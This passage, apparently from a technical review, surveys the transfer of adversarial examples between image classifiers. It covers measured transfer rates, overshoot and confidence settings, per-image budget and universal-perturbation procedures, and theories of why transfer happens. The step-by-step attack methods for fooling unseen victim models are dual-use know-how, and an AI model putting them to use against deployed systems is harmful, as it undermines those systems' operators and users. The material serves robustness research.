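Fixed-budget attacks often take much longer steps than DeepFool. In the 2015 experiments, the fast gradient sign perturbations were 13 times as long as DeepFool's on CaffeNet and 25 times as long on GoogLeNet. By the condition above, a DeepFool perturbation lengthened 13 times would cross an equally distant victim boundary at any cosine above 0.077 (an angle of up to about 85°), and one lengthened 25 times would cross it at any cosine above 0.04 (up to about 87°). These thresholds come from arithmetic rather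 than measurements of transfer, and they apply to the fast gradient sign method only by analogy because it moves in a different direction.

### Measured transfer rates

In *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2020) measured DeepFool's transfer on MNIST while studying a defence that combines many networks. They trained 15 networks of the same design, one on the original digits and the others on shifted, flipped or rotated digits. The table shows results for untargeted examples made on the network trained on the original digits. The transfer rate is the share of examples fooling this network that also fooled another, averaged over the other 14.

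| Attack | Norm and size | Examples that fooled the substitute, out of 5,000 | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | l-infinity, 0.3 | 3,538 | 49.5% |
| Projected gradient descent | l-infinity, at most 0.3 | 4,971 | 65.9% |
| Carlini and Wagner | l2, as small as possible | 2,303 | 8.0% |
| DeepFool | l2, as small as possible | 4,844 | 2.3% |

DeepFool did little better with the other networks as substitutes, averaging between 1.4% and 4.4%. But Liao and colleagues set its overshoot to 1.000001 instead of 1.02, so its examples lay almost exactly on the substitute's boundary. The perturbations also differed greatly in size. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives an l2 norm of 8.4, whereas DeepFool's perturbations averaged 2.11 on a different MNIST network in Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016).

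*Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Li, 2018), a review with its own experiments, reports higher rates for DeepFool on ImageNet. Zhang and Li made 1,000 adversarial images with each attack on Inception v3 and tested them on four other networks. The last column of the table gives the average change to a pixel value, apparently on a scale from 0 to 255. All the listed attacks are untargeted.

| Attack | AlexNet | ResNet-34 | DenseNet | VGG-19 | Average change |
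|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 66.8% | 51.9% | 51.5% | 64.8% | 15.23 |
| Iterated fast gradient sign | 39.9% | 34.4% | 33.7% | 46.7% | 8.85 |
| DeepFool | 30.5% | 16.6% | 10.5% | 16.7% | 0.49 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 4.3% | 3.9% | 2.9% | 5.3% | 0.76 |

DeepFool transferred between a fifth and just under half as often as the fast gradient sign method, with about a thirtieth of the average change. It did well for such small perturbations, but still failed on most images. It is harder to explain why DeepFool transferred more often than the Carlini and Wagner attack, since it changed the pixels less here and the Carlini and Wagner attack transferred more often on MNIST. Perhaps DeepFool tends to land further past the boundary than an optimiser that keeps shortening the perturbation, but Zhang and Li did not test this.

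Gurbaxani and Mishra (2018), in *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection*, tested a harder kind of transfer, from image classifiers to models that perform other tasks. They made adversarial images on ImageNet classifiers with DeepFool, the fast gradient sign method and the Carlini and Wagner attack. They then gave the images to two object detectors (Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet), a model that outlines each object (Mask R-CNN) and a model that writes captions. These models were trained on a different dataset but contained the same types of network as the classifiers. The researchers used DeepFool without a target label and the other two attacks with the target label "tennis ball".

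They saw no visible effect on detection or segmentation. They also concluded that the attacks did not fool the captioning model, but in one of their two examples the caption changed from a baseball player throwing a ball to one swinging a bat at it. Their evidence is example images without success rates, so it only weakly supports a general claim that such examples do not transfer.

Gurbaxani and Mishra attribute the failure to cropping, because detectors classify parts of an image at different sizes. In their tests on a classifier, an adversarial image lost its "tennis ball" label after they removed a few rows and columns of pixels or rotated the image by one degree. DeepFool was untargeted, so this image must have come from one of the other attacks. Cropping may explain DeepFool's failure, but they did not separate its effect from that of differences in the models' weights and training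 data.

### Going further past the boundary

None of these tests compared the attacks at equal norm, so they cannot separate the effect of a perturbation's length from that of its direction. The Carlini and Wagner attack allows a better comparison because it has a confidence parameter, κ, that sets how far past the boundary it goes. For an untargeted attack on an input with label c, the penalty term in its objective is

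$$h(x') = \max\Big(z_c(x') - \max_{k\neq c} z_k(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The penalty stops falling once a wrong class's logit equals the original label's if κ = 0, or exceeds it by 30 if κ = 30.

In a linear two-class model, the attack has to change the logit difference by |g(x)| + κ instead of |g(x)|. This lengthens the perturbation by a factor of 1 + κ/|g(x)|, called the overshoot. For example, if the original label leads by 10 logits, κ = 30 gives an overshoot of 4, which is enough to cross an equally distant victim boundary if the cosine between the two models' gradients is above 0.25.

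When Carlini and Wagner raised κ from 0 to 20, the transfer rate between two undefended networks rose roughly linearly and then levelled off near 100%. In *TREND*, Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) also measured how much larger the perturbations had to be to transfer more often. They trained ten networks of each type on CIFAR-10, starting from different random weights, and tested every pair. They did this for two training algorithms, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam. The table gives their results for ResNet-18. The transfer rates count only images that both networks classified correctly before the attack and that the substitute misclassified after it.

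| Attack | SGD: transfer rate | SGD: l2, l-infinity | Adam: transfer rate | Adam: l2, l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 89.9% | 1.409, 0.031 | 98.2% | 1.430, 0.031 |
| Carlini and Wagner, κ = 0 | 3.9% | 0.178, 0.019 | 3.1% | 0.141, 0.018 |
| Carlini and Wagner, κ = 30 | 82.9% | 0.991, 0.086 | 25.1% | 0.265, 0.033 |
| DeepFool | 5.5% | 0.413, 0.008 | 3.7% | 0.283, 0.006 |

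For the networks trained with SGD, raising κ to 30 multiplied the transfer rate by about 20 and made the perturbations 5.6 times as long. For those trained with Adam, the same change made the perturbations only 1.9 times as long, and transfer improved much less. A likely reason is that κ is measured in logits, not distance. If the networks were linear, these increases in length would mean that the original label typically led by about 7 logits in the SGD networks and 34 in the Adam networks. An extra 30 logits would therefore lengthen the perturbations by a much smaller proportion in the Adam networks.

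In the Adam columns, the Carlini and Wagner perturbations with κ = 30 also had nearly the same l2 norm as DeepFool's (0.265 and 0.283), but they transferred 25.1% of the time, compared with 3.7% for DeepFool's. With κ = 0, the Carlini and Wagner attack crossed the substitute's decision boundary at a norm of 0.141, so nearly half the length of the κ = 30 perturbations was beyond the boundary. DeepFool took a less direct route, and almost all of its perturbations' length went into reaching the boundary.

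However, the largest change to any pixel value (the l-infinity norm) was 0.033 for Carlini and Wagner and 0.006 for DeepFool. Ravikumar and colleagues do not state which version of DeepFool they used, but the sizes suggest the l-infinity one. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing them all by the same amount gives an l2 norm √3072 ≈ 55 times the l-infinity norm. In the table, this ratio is 52 and 47 for DeepFool and between 8 and 12 for Carlini and Wagner.

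The Carlini and Wagner attack had a smaller advantage over DeepFool in another comparison from the same experiments, where the perturbations were also similar in size. On VGG-11 networks trained with Adam, the Carlini and Wagner attack with κ = 30 transferred 5.9% of the time at an l2 norm of 0.369, and DeepFool transferred 2.2% of the time at 0.340. Across all the networks that Ravikumar and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, DeepFool's transfer rate ranged from 1.5% to 15.8%, while the rate for projected gradient descent ranged from 49% to 98%.

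Ravikumar and colleagues advise against using DeepFool for transfer attacks because raising its confidence would defeat its aim of finding small perturbations. An attacker who cares only about fooling the victim could keep DeepFool's direction and lengthen the step. None of these studies reports trying DeepFool with a large overshoot. The most relevant evidence comes from Szegedy and colleagues, who greatly increased transfer by lengthening near-minimal perturbations. Kurakin and colleagues likewise found that the transfer rate of each of their fixed-budget attacks increased with the budget.

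But *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a comparison of 18 ImageNet models, found that a higher κ improved the Carlini and Wagner attack's transfer only slightly. The attack still transferred less often than the iterated fast gradient sign method. In the two-boundary model, the gain would be small if the two normals were nearly at right angles, because a longer step along one normal would barely approach the other boundary.

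### Keeping transferable perturbations small

An attacker who wants both transfer and a small perturbation would ideally solve the minimal-perturbation problem for the victim, but this requires knowing where the victim's boundary is. Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes*, estimate the necessary size with models that the attacker already has. They divide these into training models, which they use to compute the perturbation, and validation models, which they use only to decide when it is large enough:

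1. Run a fixed-budget attack on the training models with a small budget, such as 4 on a scale from 0 to 255.
2. Check what probability the validation models give to the correct label.
3. If the probability is below a threshold η, stop and use this image.
4. Otherwise, increase the budget and continue the attack from the current image, up to a maximum of 20.

The validation models work like held-out data in ordinary training. A perturbation that fools only the training models is overfitted to them, while one that also fools the validation models is more likely to fool an unknown victim. Each image has its own perturbation budget, so an image close to the decision boundary receives only a small change.

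In the main experiment, the attacker had six ImageNet models, three of each kind, and the victim was Inception-ResNet-v2. The table compares the method with the same attacks using one budget for all images. The attacks are variants of the iterated fast gradient sign method. The transfer rates cover all 1,000 images, nearly all of which the models classified correctly before the attack. The paper gives a score that averages 1/ε over the successful images, and the typical budgets are the inverse of that score.

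| Attack | One budget: transfer rate | One budget: typical size | Budget chosen per image: transfer rate | Budget chosen per image: typical size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI-FGSM | 61.1% | 13.2 | 69.4% | 12.2 |
| DTMI-FGSM | 63.9% | 8.7 | 69.4% | 7.4 |
| Admix-DTI-FGSM | 68.1% | 8.0 | 82.5% | 7.7 |

Choosing the budget for each image improved both measures in every row. However, the comparison favors the method because the single-budget attack appears to use only the three training models. An attacker with six models could attack all of them together, which might also improve transfer. The experiment was also not strictly query-free, because the threshold η came from queries to the victim.

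The same method won a 2021 competition in which 1,559 teams submitted adversarial images without access to the victim models. Human judges rated its images about 24% higher in quality than those of the runner-up. These results suggest that the method is useful in practice, although the teams' attacks also differed in ways other than how they chose budgets.

These perturbations are still much larger than white-box ones. Carlini and Wagner, with access to Inception v3's gradients, fooled it with an average l-infinity change of 0.004 of the pixel range, or about 1 on the scale from 0 to 255. The transferable perturbations typically had to reach 7 or more on that scale to fool Inception-ResNet-v2, a related network.

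### Universal perturbations

DeepFool's steps can also contribute to a perturbation that transfers well if the attacker combines the steps from many images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for a single vector v that changes a model's label for most images:

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi, \qquad P\big(f(x+v)\neq f(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

Here ξ limits the size of v, and δ is the share of images on which it may fail. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), another review, outlines how the method builds v from DeepFool perturbations. In full, the procedure is as follows:

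1. Start with v = 0.
2. For the next image x_i, check whether the model already changes its label when v is added. If it does, go on to the next image.
3. Otherwise, run DeepFool from x_i + v to find a small further perturbation that changes the label.
4. Add this perturbation to v. If v is now larger than ξ, project it back to the nearest vector of the permitted size.
5. After going through all the images, measure the share that v fools, and make another pass if it is below 1 − δ.

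The attacker needs only a small part of the dataset to compute v, which also works on new images. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), universal perturbations with norms of at most 4% of the images' norms fooled the networks they were made for on about 80% or more of the images. The 4% limit is roughly 15 to 20 times the relative size of DeepFool's perturbations on CaffeNet and GoogLeNet.

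Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested how universal perturbations transfer between six ImageNet architectures. Zhang and Li included the same kind of perturbation in their experiments on Inception v3. Two later methods compute universal perturbations differently. *Fast Feature Fool* (2017) uses no training images, and *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) makes perturbations for individual classes. The table gives transfer rates from one substitute in each study. The rates for the last two studies include every image whose label changes, even if the original label was wrong.

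| Study | Substitute | Transfer rate to other networks |
|---|---|---|
| *Universal adversarial perturbations* | VGG-19 | above 53% on all five |
| Zhang and Li | Inception v3 | 23.2–44.2% on four |
| *Fast Feature Fool* | GoogLeNet | at least 40.2% |
| *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* | ResNet-18 | 33.3–49.4% |

Universal perturbations transfer more often than single DeepFool perturbations partly because they are larger. In Zhang and Li's experiments, the universal perturbation changed pixel values by 6.01 on average, about 12 times as much as DeepFool, and it transferred 1.4 to 2.2 times as often. Size is not the only factor, since random perturbations in the class-wise study changed the label for only 8–10% of images.

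The direction of a universal perturbation is probably less specific to one image and one model than the direction of a single DeepFool step. Suppose that each step has length 1 and a component of 0.1 (an invented figure) along a direction u shared by all images, and that the rest of each step points in an unrelated direction. Over 100 steps, the components along u add up to 10. The unrelated parts mostly cancel, leaving a length of about √100 × 0.995 ≈ 10. The sum therefore has a cosine of about 0.7 with u, compared with 0.1 for a single step. If the victim is also sensitive to changes along u, the sum is much more likely to fool it.

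The full algorithm also skips images that v already fools and keeps projecting v back to the permitted size. A direction shared by many images is not necessarily shared by many models, but the measured transfer rates suggest that it often is. *Fast Feature Fool* achieved an average transfer rate of 41.3% over five networks without using DeepFool or any training images, so accumulating DeepFool steps is only one way to find such directions.

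An attacker who can compute a separate perturbation for every image may not need a universal one. The iterated fast gradient sign method beat the universal perturbation by 5 to 11 percentage points on three of Zhang and Li's four victims and trailed it by 4 on the other, AlexNet. However, its average change to the image was about 50% larger. The universal perturbation's main advantage is that the attacker can compute it once and add it to any image.

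Attackers can also combine DeepFool perturbations from several models on the same image. Liao and colleagues did this against an ensemble, a group of networks that make a joint prediction. They repeatedly computed DeepFool perturbations for each network not yet fooled and combined them, up to a limit on the total l2 norm. This reduced the ensemble's accuracy to about 20%, whereas DeepFool examples made on a single member had lowered it only slightly. The attacker had full access to every network in the ensemble, so the result does not measure transfer to an unseen victim.

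## Why do separately trained models share adversarial examples?

Measured rates of transfer between separately trained models are far higher than they would be if the models' decision boundaries were unrelated. Two unrelated directions in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so an adversarial example for one model would then affect the other about as much as random noise. The models must therefore have something in common, but researchers disagree about what it is.

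### Similar linear functions

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed transfer to the same linearity that makes the fast gradient sign method work. If a network is nearly linear around an input, any perturbation with a positive dot product with the loss gradient raises the loss, and a long enough one changes the label. Adversarial examples then fill broad regions instead of isolated pockets. When Goodfellow and colleagues varied the step length ε for one MNIST image, the network's logits changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε.

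Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples transfer between neural networks because the networks all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. A linear classifier learns similar weights from different parts of the data. For example, a pixel that is usually bright in 7s and dark in 3s gets a positive weight for 7 from either half of the dataset.

If they are right, models should often make the same mistake. Goodfellow and colleagues used a deep network to make adversarial digits, then gave them to a linear classifier and to a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is confident only near stored template points. When the deep network and the linear classifier both misclassified a digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For the deep network and the RBF network, the figure was 54.3%. The gap supports the hypothesis, but 54.3% is still far above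 chance, even though the RBF network is supposed to be very non-linear. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as a sign that the RBF network is partly linear too, though they accepted that their hypothesis does not explain every shared mistake. Alternatively, some perturbed digits may look more like one wrong digit than the others.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the linear explanation. A network of rectified linear units is exactly linear within each of many small regions, and the paper counts the regions between an image and its fast gradient sign example. It found many, and more than in random directions, which it treats as a refutation. The count alone does not settle whether the explanation is wrong, because a line with a hundred tiny bends can still be almost straight, but it makes it unlikely that networks are unusually linear in adversarial directions.

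### Nearly perpendicular gradients

Liu and colleagues found a more serious problem, which is that different models' loss gradients are almost orthogonal. They measured gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between two models' loss gradients at the same image, for three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, all trained on ImageNet. Networks with similar weights should have cosines near 1, but the average for each pair was between 0.01 and 0.04, even for two ResNets. If both models' boundaries were flat and equally far from the image, then at a cosine of 0.02, a perturbation just large enough to fool the substitute would have to be made 50 times as large to fool the victim.

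These networks normally take images of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 values. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.0026, positive or negative. The measured average cosines are all positive and 4 to 15 times as large, so the networks appear to share a small part of their gradients.

A single long step along the gradient of one network, the substitute, fooled the other networks most of the time. With a root-mean-square change of about 23 on a scale from 0 to 255, the other networks correctly classified only 7–25% of the images, all of which they had classified correctly before the attack. With random noise of the same size, they classified 67–86% correctly. An optimiser produced much smaller perturbations, with root-mean-square changes of 1.2 to 1.6, which fooled the substitute every time, but the other networks still classified 84–100% of those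 images correctly.

Liu and colleagues plotted the labels that five networks gave to altered versions of a photograph of an anemone fish. They altered the photograph along two directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random direction perpendicular to it. Each network labelled the fish correctly only in a central region of the plot, and the five regions had nearly the same outline. All five were narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction. A large change along that gradient therefore made every network mislabel the fish, even though the other networks' own gradients pointed elsewhere.

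A step in the opposite direction, which at first makes VGG-16 more confident in the correct label, also reached the boundaries sooner than a random step. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the gradient changing as the image changes. The gradient at the original image is therefore a poor guide to more distant boundaries. VGG-16's region also had a small hole that the other models' regions lacked. A small perturbation that lands in such a hole fools only VGG-16, which may partly explain why small perturbations transfer badly. However, these maps come from a single image.

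Long steps could transfer better than the cosines suggest, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose each network's gradient is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a network-specific part of length 7. If the specific parts are perpendicular to each other and to the shared part, the two gradients have a cosine of 1/(1² + 7²) = 0.02. If the victim's specific part also keeps changing direction, so that it averages out over a long step, the victim's average slope is just the shared part, which has a cosine of 1/√50 ≈ 0.14 with the substitute's gradient. The required overshoot then falls from 50 to about 7. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

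When two of the networks misclassified an image perturbed along VGG-16's gradient, they gave it the same wrong label in 13–35% of cases. That is well above chance with 1,000 labels, but it is weak support for the idea that all the networks approximate one linear classifier. The networks seem to have similar boundaries around the correct class, but to differ much more in which classes lie beyond them.

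### Shared directions and neighbouring boundaries

If each model had only one adversarial direction at a given input, transfer would require two models' directions to nearly coincide. The more directions each model has, the more likely they are to overlap. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted them by looking for perpendicular perturbations r₁, …, r_k, each no longer than ε, that all raise the loss by at least γ. If g is the loss gradient and the loss is roughly linear, the largest possible number is

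$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{1}{\alpha^2} \right\rfloor, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\gamma}{\epsilon\,\|g\|_2}$$

up to the number of input dimensions. Here α is the smallest cosine with g that a perturbation of length ε can have and still raise the loss by γ. (The paper prints this ratio upside down, which would make α greater than 1 for most successful attacks.) The squared cosines between g and a set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so no more than 1/α² directions can each have a cosine of α. If a full step along the gradient raises the loss by five times the required amount, then α = 0.2 and there are 25 directions.

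They then tested the directions on real networks, using perturbations with an l2 norm of 5 on MNIST. For two fully connected networks, an average of 44 perpendicular directions fooled the substitute, and 25 of them also fooled the victim. For two convolutional networks, an average of 15 fooled the substitute, and 2 of them also fooled the victim. Random combinations of the directions did better, fooling the convolutional victim 63% of the time. This makes sense if the combinations used positive weights, because the sum of several directions that are each slightly aligned with the gradient is much more closely aligned with it.

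Tramèr and colleagues also tried a method that searches only the region around the input where the network is exactly linear. It found between two and three directions per image, and its perturbations transferred 17% of the time, compared with 95% for a single long gradient step. Perturbations that fool a network close to the input are often specific to that network, as Liu and colleagues also found with small perturbations.

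Tramèr and colleagues avoided the problem of angles by measuring the distance from a data point to each model's boundary along the same direction. For two neural networks, in the adversarial direction computed on the substitute, the substitute's boundary was 1.64 away on average and the gap between the two boundaries was 0.32. Even when the victim's boundary is further away, a perturbation of 1.64 + 0.32 = 1.96, about 1.2 times the distance to the substitute's boundary, is typically long enough to cross both. A modest overshoot is enough whenever the gap between the boundaries is small compared with their distance from the data, but DeepFool's default factor of 1.02 is too small.

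The gap between two models' decision boundaries was smaller than the distance from the data to the boundary for most pairs of models, including pairs of different types. This was also true in random directions and in directions towards images of another class. The exception was the support vector machine as a substitute, whose adversarial directions gave much larger gaps, which the researchers attribute to how they implemented it. All of these figures are averages on small datasets, and they describe transfer more than they explain it, because they don't show why the boundaries are so close.

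Separately trained models share adversarial examples partly because of the data. Tramèr and colleagues computed the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, then used it to shift each digit towards the other class by a length of 4. They used no model to make these perturbations, and the digits remained readable. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. Accurate classifiers have to respond to the differences between the classes, so they are likely to share some vulnerability to changes along those differences.

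### A task on which transfer fails

Tramèr and colleagues then built a task on which two accurate and vulnerable models share almost no adversarial examples. They first trained a linear classifier and a quadratic one, which can also use products of pixels, on images of 3s and 7s. Both were over 98% accurate, and adversarial examples transferred between them more than 60% of the time. They then altered two pixels in the centre of every image, allowing negative values. In 3s, one of these pixels was positive and the other negative, while in 7s both had the same sign.

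The product of the two pixels now identifies the digit perfectly. The quadratic classifier learns to use it, but the linear one cannot, because neither pixel is informative by itself. After training on the altered images, the linear classifier was still vulnerable to ordinary gradient perturbations, and the quadratic one was vulnerable to a change in the sign of the product. Each kind of perturbation fooled only one of the models, so an attacker had to combine them to fool both.

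The pixels are artificial, and the researchers left open whether any real dataset behaves this way. But the task shows that adversarial examples don't always transfer between two models that are both accurate and vulnerable. For transfer, the models also have to rely on the same patterns in the data.

### Predictive patterns that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made shared patterns the centre of their explanation. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does after the worst permitted perturbation:

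$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful but non-robust feature is correlated with the label, but an attacker can reverse that correlation. For example, if a faint texture has a correlation of 0.1 with "cat" and a permitted perturbation can shift the correlation by 0.3, the attacker can make it −0.2 (these figures are invented). Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any useful feature, whether or not people can see it. Two networks trained on similar images will therefore tend to learn the same faint textures, and a perturbation that reverses those textures' correlation with the label will fool both.

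To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets that look mislabelled to a person. For example, they took an image of a dog, perturbed it slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They trained a new network on only these images, then tested it on ordinary images with correct labels. In one version, they chose each new label at random. In the other, they gave every image of a given class the same wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible object would learn to call dogs cats and fail the test.

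| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary images from a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, one fixed wrong label per class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also help to classify unaltered images.

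To connect this to transfer, they trained five architectures on the fixed-label set, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from this set were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples after normal training. Their explanation implies this trend, but the evidence covers only five architectures.

### Replies to the experiment

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several replies published in 2019, Goh asked whether the perturbations had added faint traces of robust features, such as a hint of a cat's visible shape. He trained a linear model on ten provably robust features. With random labels, it reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so robust features account for part of the 63.3%. With fixed wrong labels, it reached only 6.8%, worse than guessing. The 43.7% result with fixed wrong labels is therefore stronger evidence than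 the 63.3% result, although it is lower.

Wallace (2019) argues in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that the result is a special case of learning from another model's errors. He trained a network on unmodified images with entirely wrong labels, and it still generalised to the original test set. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that such a network learns the features behind the first model's errors. If a model associates green with frogs and so labels a horse on grass "frog", a network trained on that label learns a useful association between green and frogs. On this reading, Wallace's result supports their account, but it also means that a network can learn from wrong labels without adversarial perturbations.

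Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that fool one network f and nothing else. He trained ten more networks f₁, …, f₁₀ of the same design and minimised

$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y)$$

where t is the wrong label and y the correct one. The first term pushes f towards the wrong label, while the second keeps the other ten correct. With a small l-infinity budget, his examples fooled f 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of them made a newly trained network predict the same wrong label. For standard projected gradient descent, the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%.

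He then repeated the mislabelling experiment. A network trained on standard perturbations classified 23.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 2.5% for a network trained on his perturbations. The second network had instead learned to associate the visible objects with their wrong labels.

Nakkiran also showed that vulnerability can arise without any fragile pattern in the data. He trained a network to separate almost entirely black images from almost entirely white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. A linear classifier can solve this task even if every pixel changes by 0.9. But once the network had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 fooled it on almost every test image. Stopping training early produced a robust network.

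Engstrom and colleagues accepted both findings and said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They pointed out that Nakkiran's examples don't transfer, that a new network learns nothing useful from them, and that they fit the trend across the five architectures. The exchange therefore strengthened their explanation of transfer, though it doesn't account for all adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs" that do not.

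A later paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), examines these features across different ways of training. According to the summary in *Natural Jammers* (2026), it concludes that they are shortcuts that are useful only when a network learns from labels. This weakens the claim that the features are simply properties of the data. It is less of a problem for explaining transfer between image classifiers, which usually learn from labels.

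### Shared structure inside networks

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues look for a mechanism in how networks store information. They start from the observation that networks represent more features than a layer has dimensions. The directions for different features then cannot all be perpendicular, so activating one feature also slightly activates others. Suppose, using invented figures, that the direction for "whiskers" has a cosine of 0.1 with the directions for ten unrelated features. Raising each of the ten by 0.2 raises the reading for whiskers by 10 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.2, although nothing resembling whiskers is in the image.

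Stevinson and colleagues controlled the amount of superposition in synthetic settings and found that superposition was enough to make networks vulnerable. They also found that models trained on similar data develop similar patterns of interference, which would explain transfer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) suggests that superposition might be the primary cause of adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues' results in small synthetic networks do not establish how much of the transfer between large image classifiers is due to superposition.

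*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) shows that networks can share adversarial examples without having matching representations. If a network computes features φ(x) and outputs wᵀφ(x), rotating both the features and the weights by the same matrix Q gives a second network with the same output for every input, since (Qw)ᵀQφ(x) = wᵀφ(x). Any perturbation of the input therefore transfers perfectly between the two networks. A perturbation added directly to the features along w usually fails to transfer, because a random rotation in many dimensions makes w and Qw nearly perpendicular. In the paper's experiments on image classifiers, perturbations likewise transferred when applied to the input but not when applied to internal representations.

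This is evidence against any account that requires two networks to represent features in the same internal directions. The superposition account does not require shared directions, because a rotation preserves the angles between features and therefore the interference between them.

Research on adversarially trained networks suggests that sharing visible features is enough for models to share adversarial examples. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* measured the similarity between the image regions to which different classifiers are adversarially sensitive. The similarity was near zero between two ordinary classifiers, and between an ordinary and a robust one, but consistently positive between robust ones. Transfer followed the same pattern. *Defense That Attacks* also found that adversarially trained networks rely on the same meaningful regions and are vulnerable to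 each other's examples. Robust training is supposed to remove non-robust features, so if models shared only these hidden, fragile patterns, robust networks should share fewer adversarial examples.

The kind of similarity that matters may also depend on the attack. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, transfer depended more on the detectors sharing an underlying architecture for one attack, and more on shared pre-training and training data for a version of the Carlini and Wagner attack. The study did not measure gradients or representations, so its explanation of this difference is only a suggestion.

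### Which explanations are compatible?

Several of these explanations can be true together because they explain different things. Approximate linearity explains how many small changes to an input add up to a large change in the output. Neighbouring boundaries explain why a modest overshoot is often enough for an example to transfer, and shared predictive patterns would explain why the boundaries are close. Superposition could be how a network comes to respond to such patterns. The strong version of the linear explanation, in which all networks approximate the same linear classifier, does not fit the finding that different models' gradients are nearly perpendicular on ImageNet.

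The feature account holds that a transferable perturbation contains patterns that help to classify ordinary images, whereas the superposition account holds that it may only combine unrelated features that happen to interfere in both networks, like the ten that imitate whiskers. Nakkiran tested perturbations that do not transfer and found that a new network learns nothing useful from them. It would be more informative to find perturbations that transfer widely and train a new network on them with the wrong labels. If training on some of them left the network unable to classify ordinary images, useful features could not fully explain transfer.

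## What predicts how well a given substitute works against a given victim?

Some pairs of models share far more adversarial examples than others. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) related transfer to the size of the victim's loss gradient, how closely that gradient aligns with the substitute's, and how much the substitute's loss varies.

### Budget, gradient size and alignment

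Demontis and colleagues measure transfer by the victim's loss on the perturbed input, not by whether the label changes. Let L_v be the victim's loss and L_s the substitute's. For a small perturbation δ, the victim's loss is approximately linear:

$$L_v(x+\delta,y)\approx L_v(x,y)+\delta^\top\nabla_x L_v(x,y)$$

The attacker cannot see the victim's gradient, so the best available choice is the perturbation that most raises the substitute's loss. If that loss is also roughly linear and the budget is an l2 norm of ε, the best choice is a step of length ε along the substitute's gradient:

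$$\delta=\epsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x L_s}{\|\nabla_x L_s\|_2}$$

Inserting this step into the approximation gives the increase in the victim's loss:

$$\Delta L_v\approx\epsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x L_s^\top\nabla_x L_v}{\|\nabla_x L_s\|_2}=\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L_v\|_2\cos t\;\le\;\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L_v\|_2$$

Here t is the angle between the two gradients, and cos t is the gradient alignment. The upper bound on the right is the increase that a white-box attacker would achieve, so the alignment is the fraction of that increase that the transferred attack achieves.

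For example, suppose the input has two components, and the substitute's gradient is (3, 4), with length 5, while the victim's is (2, 0), with length 2. Their cosine is 6/(5 × 2) = 0.6. With a budget of 0.5, the attacker's step is (0.3, 0.4), which raises the victim's loss by 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. The formula gives the same answer, 0.5 × 2 × 0.6. A white-box attacker would raise it by 0.5 × 2 = 1. Making the substitute's gradient ten times as long would not change the result, because the attacker uses only its direction.

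Whether the label changes also depends on the image. For two classes, Demontis and colleagues use a loss equal to minus the model's lead for the correct label, so the label changes once the loss has risen by more than that lead. If the victim's lead is 0.9, the white-box attack in the example succeeds and the transferred one fails. The transferred attack would need a budget of 0.9/(2 × 0.6) = 0.75, which matches the condition for two flat boundaries.

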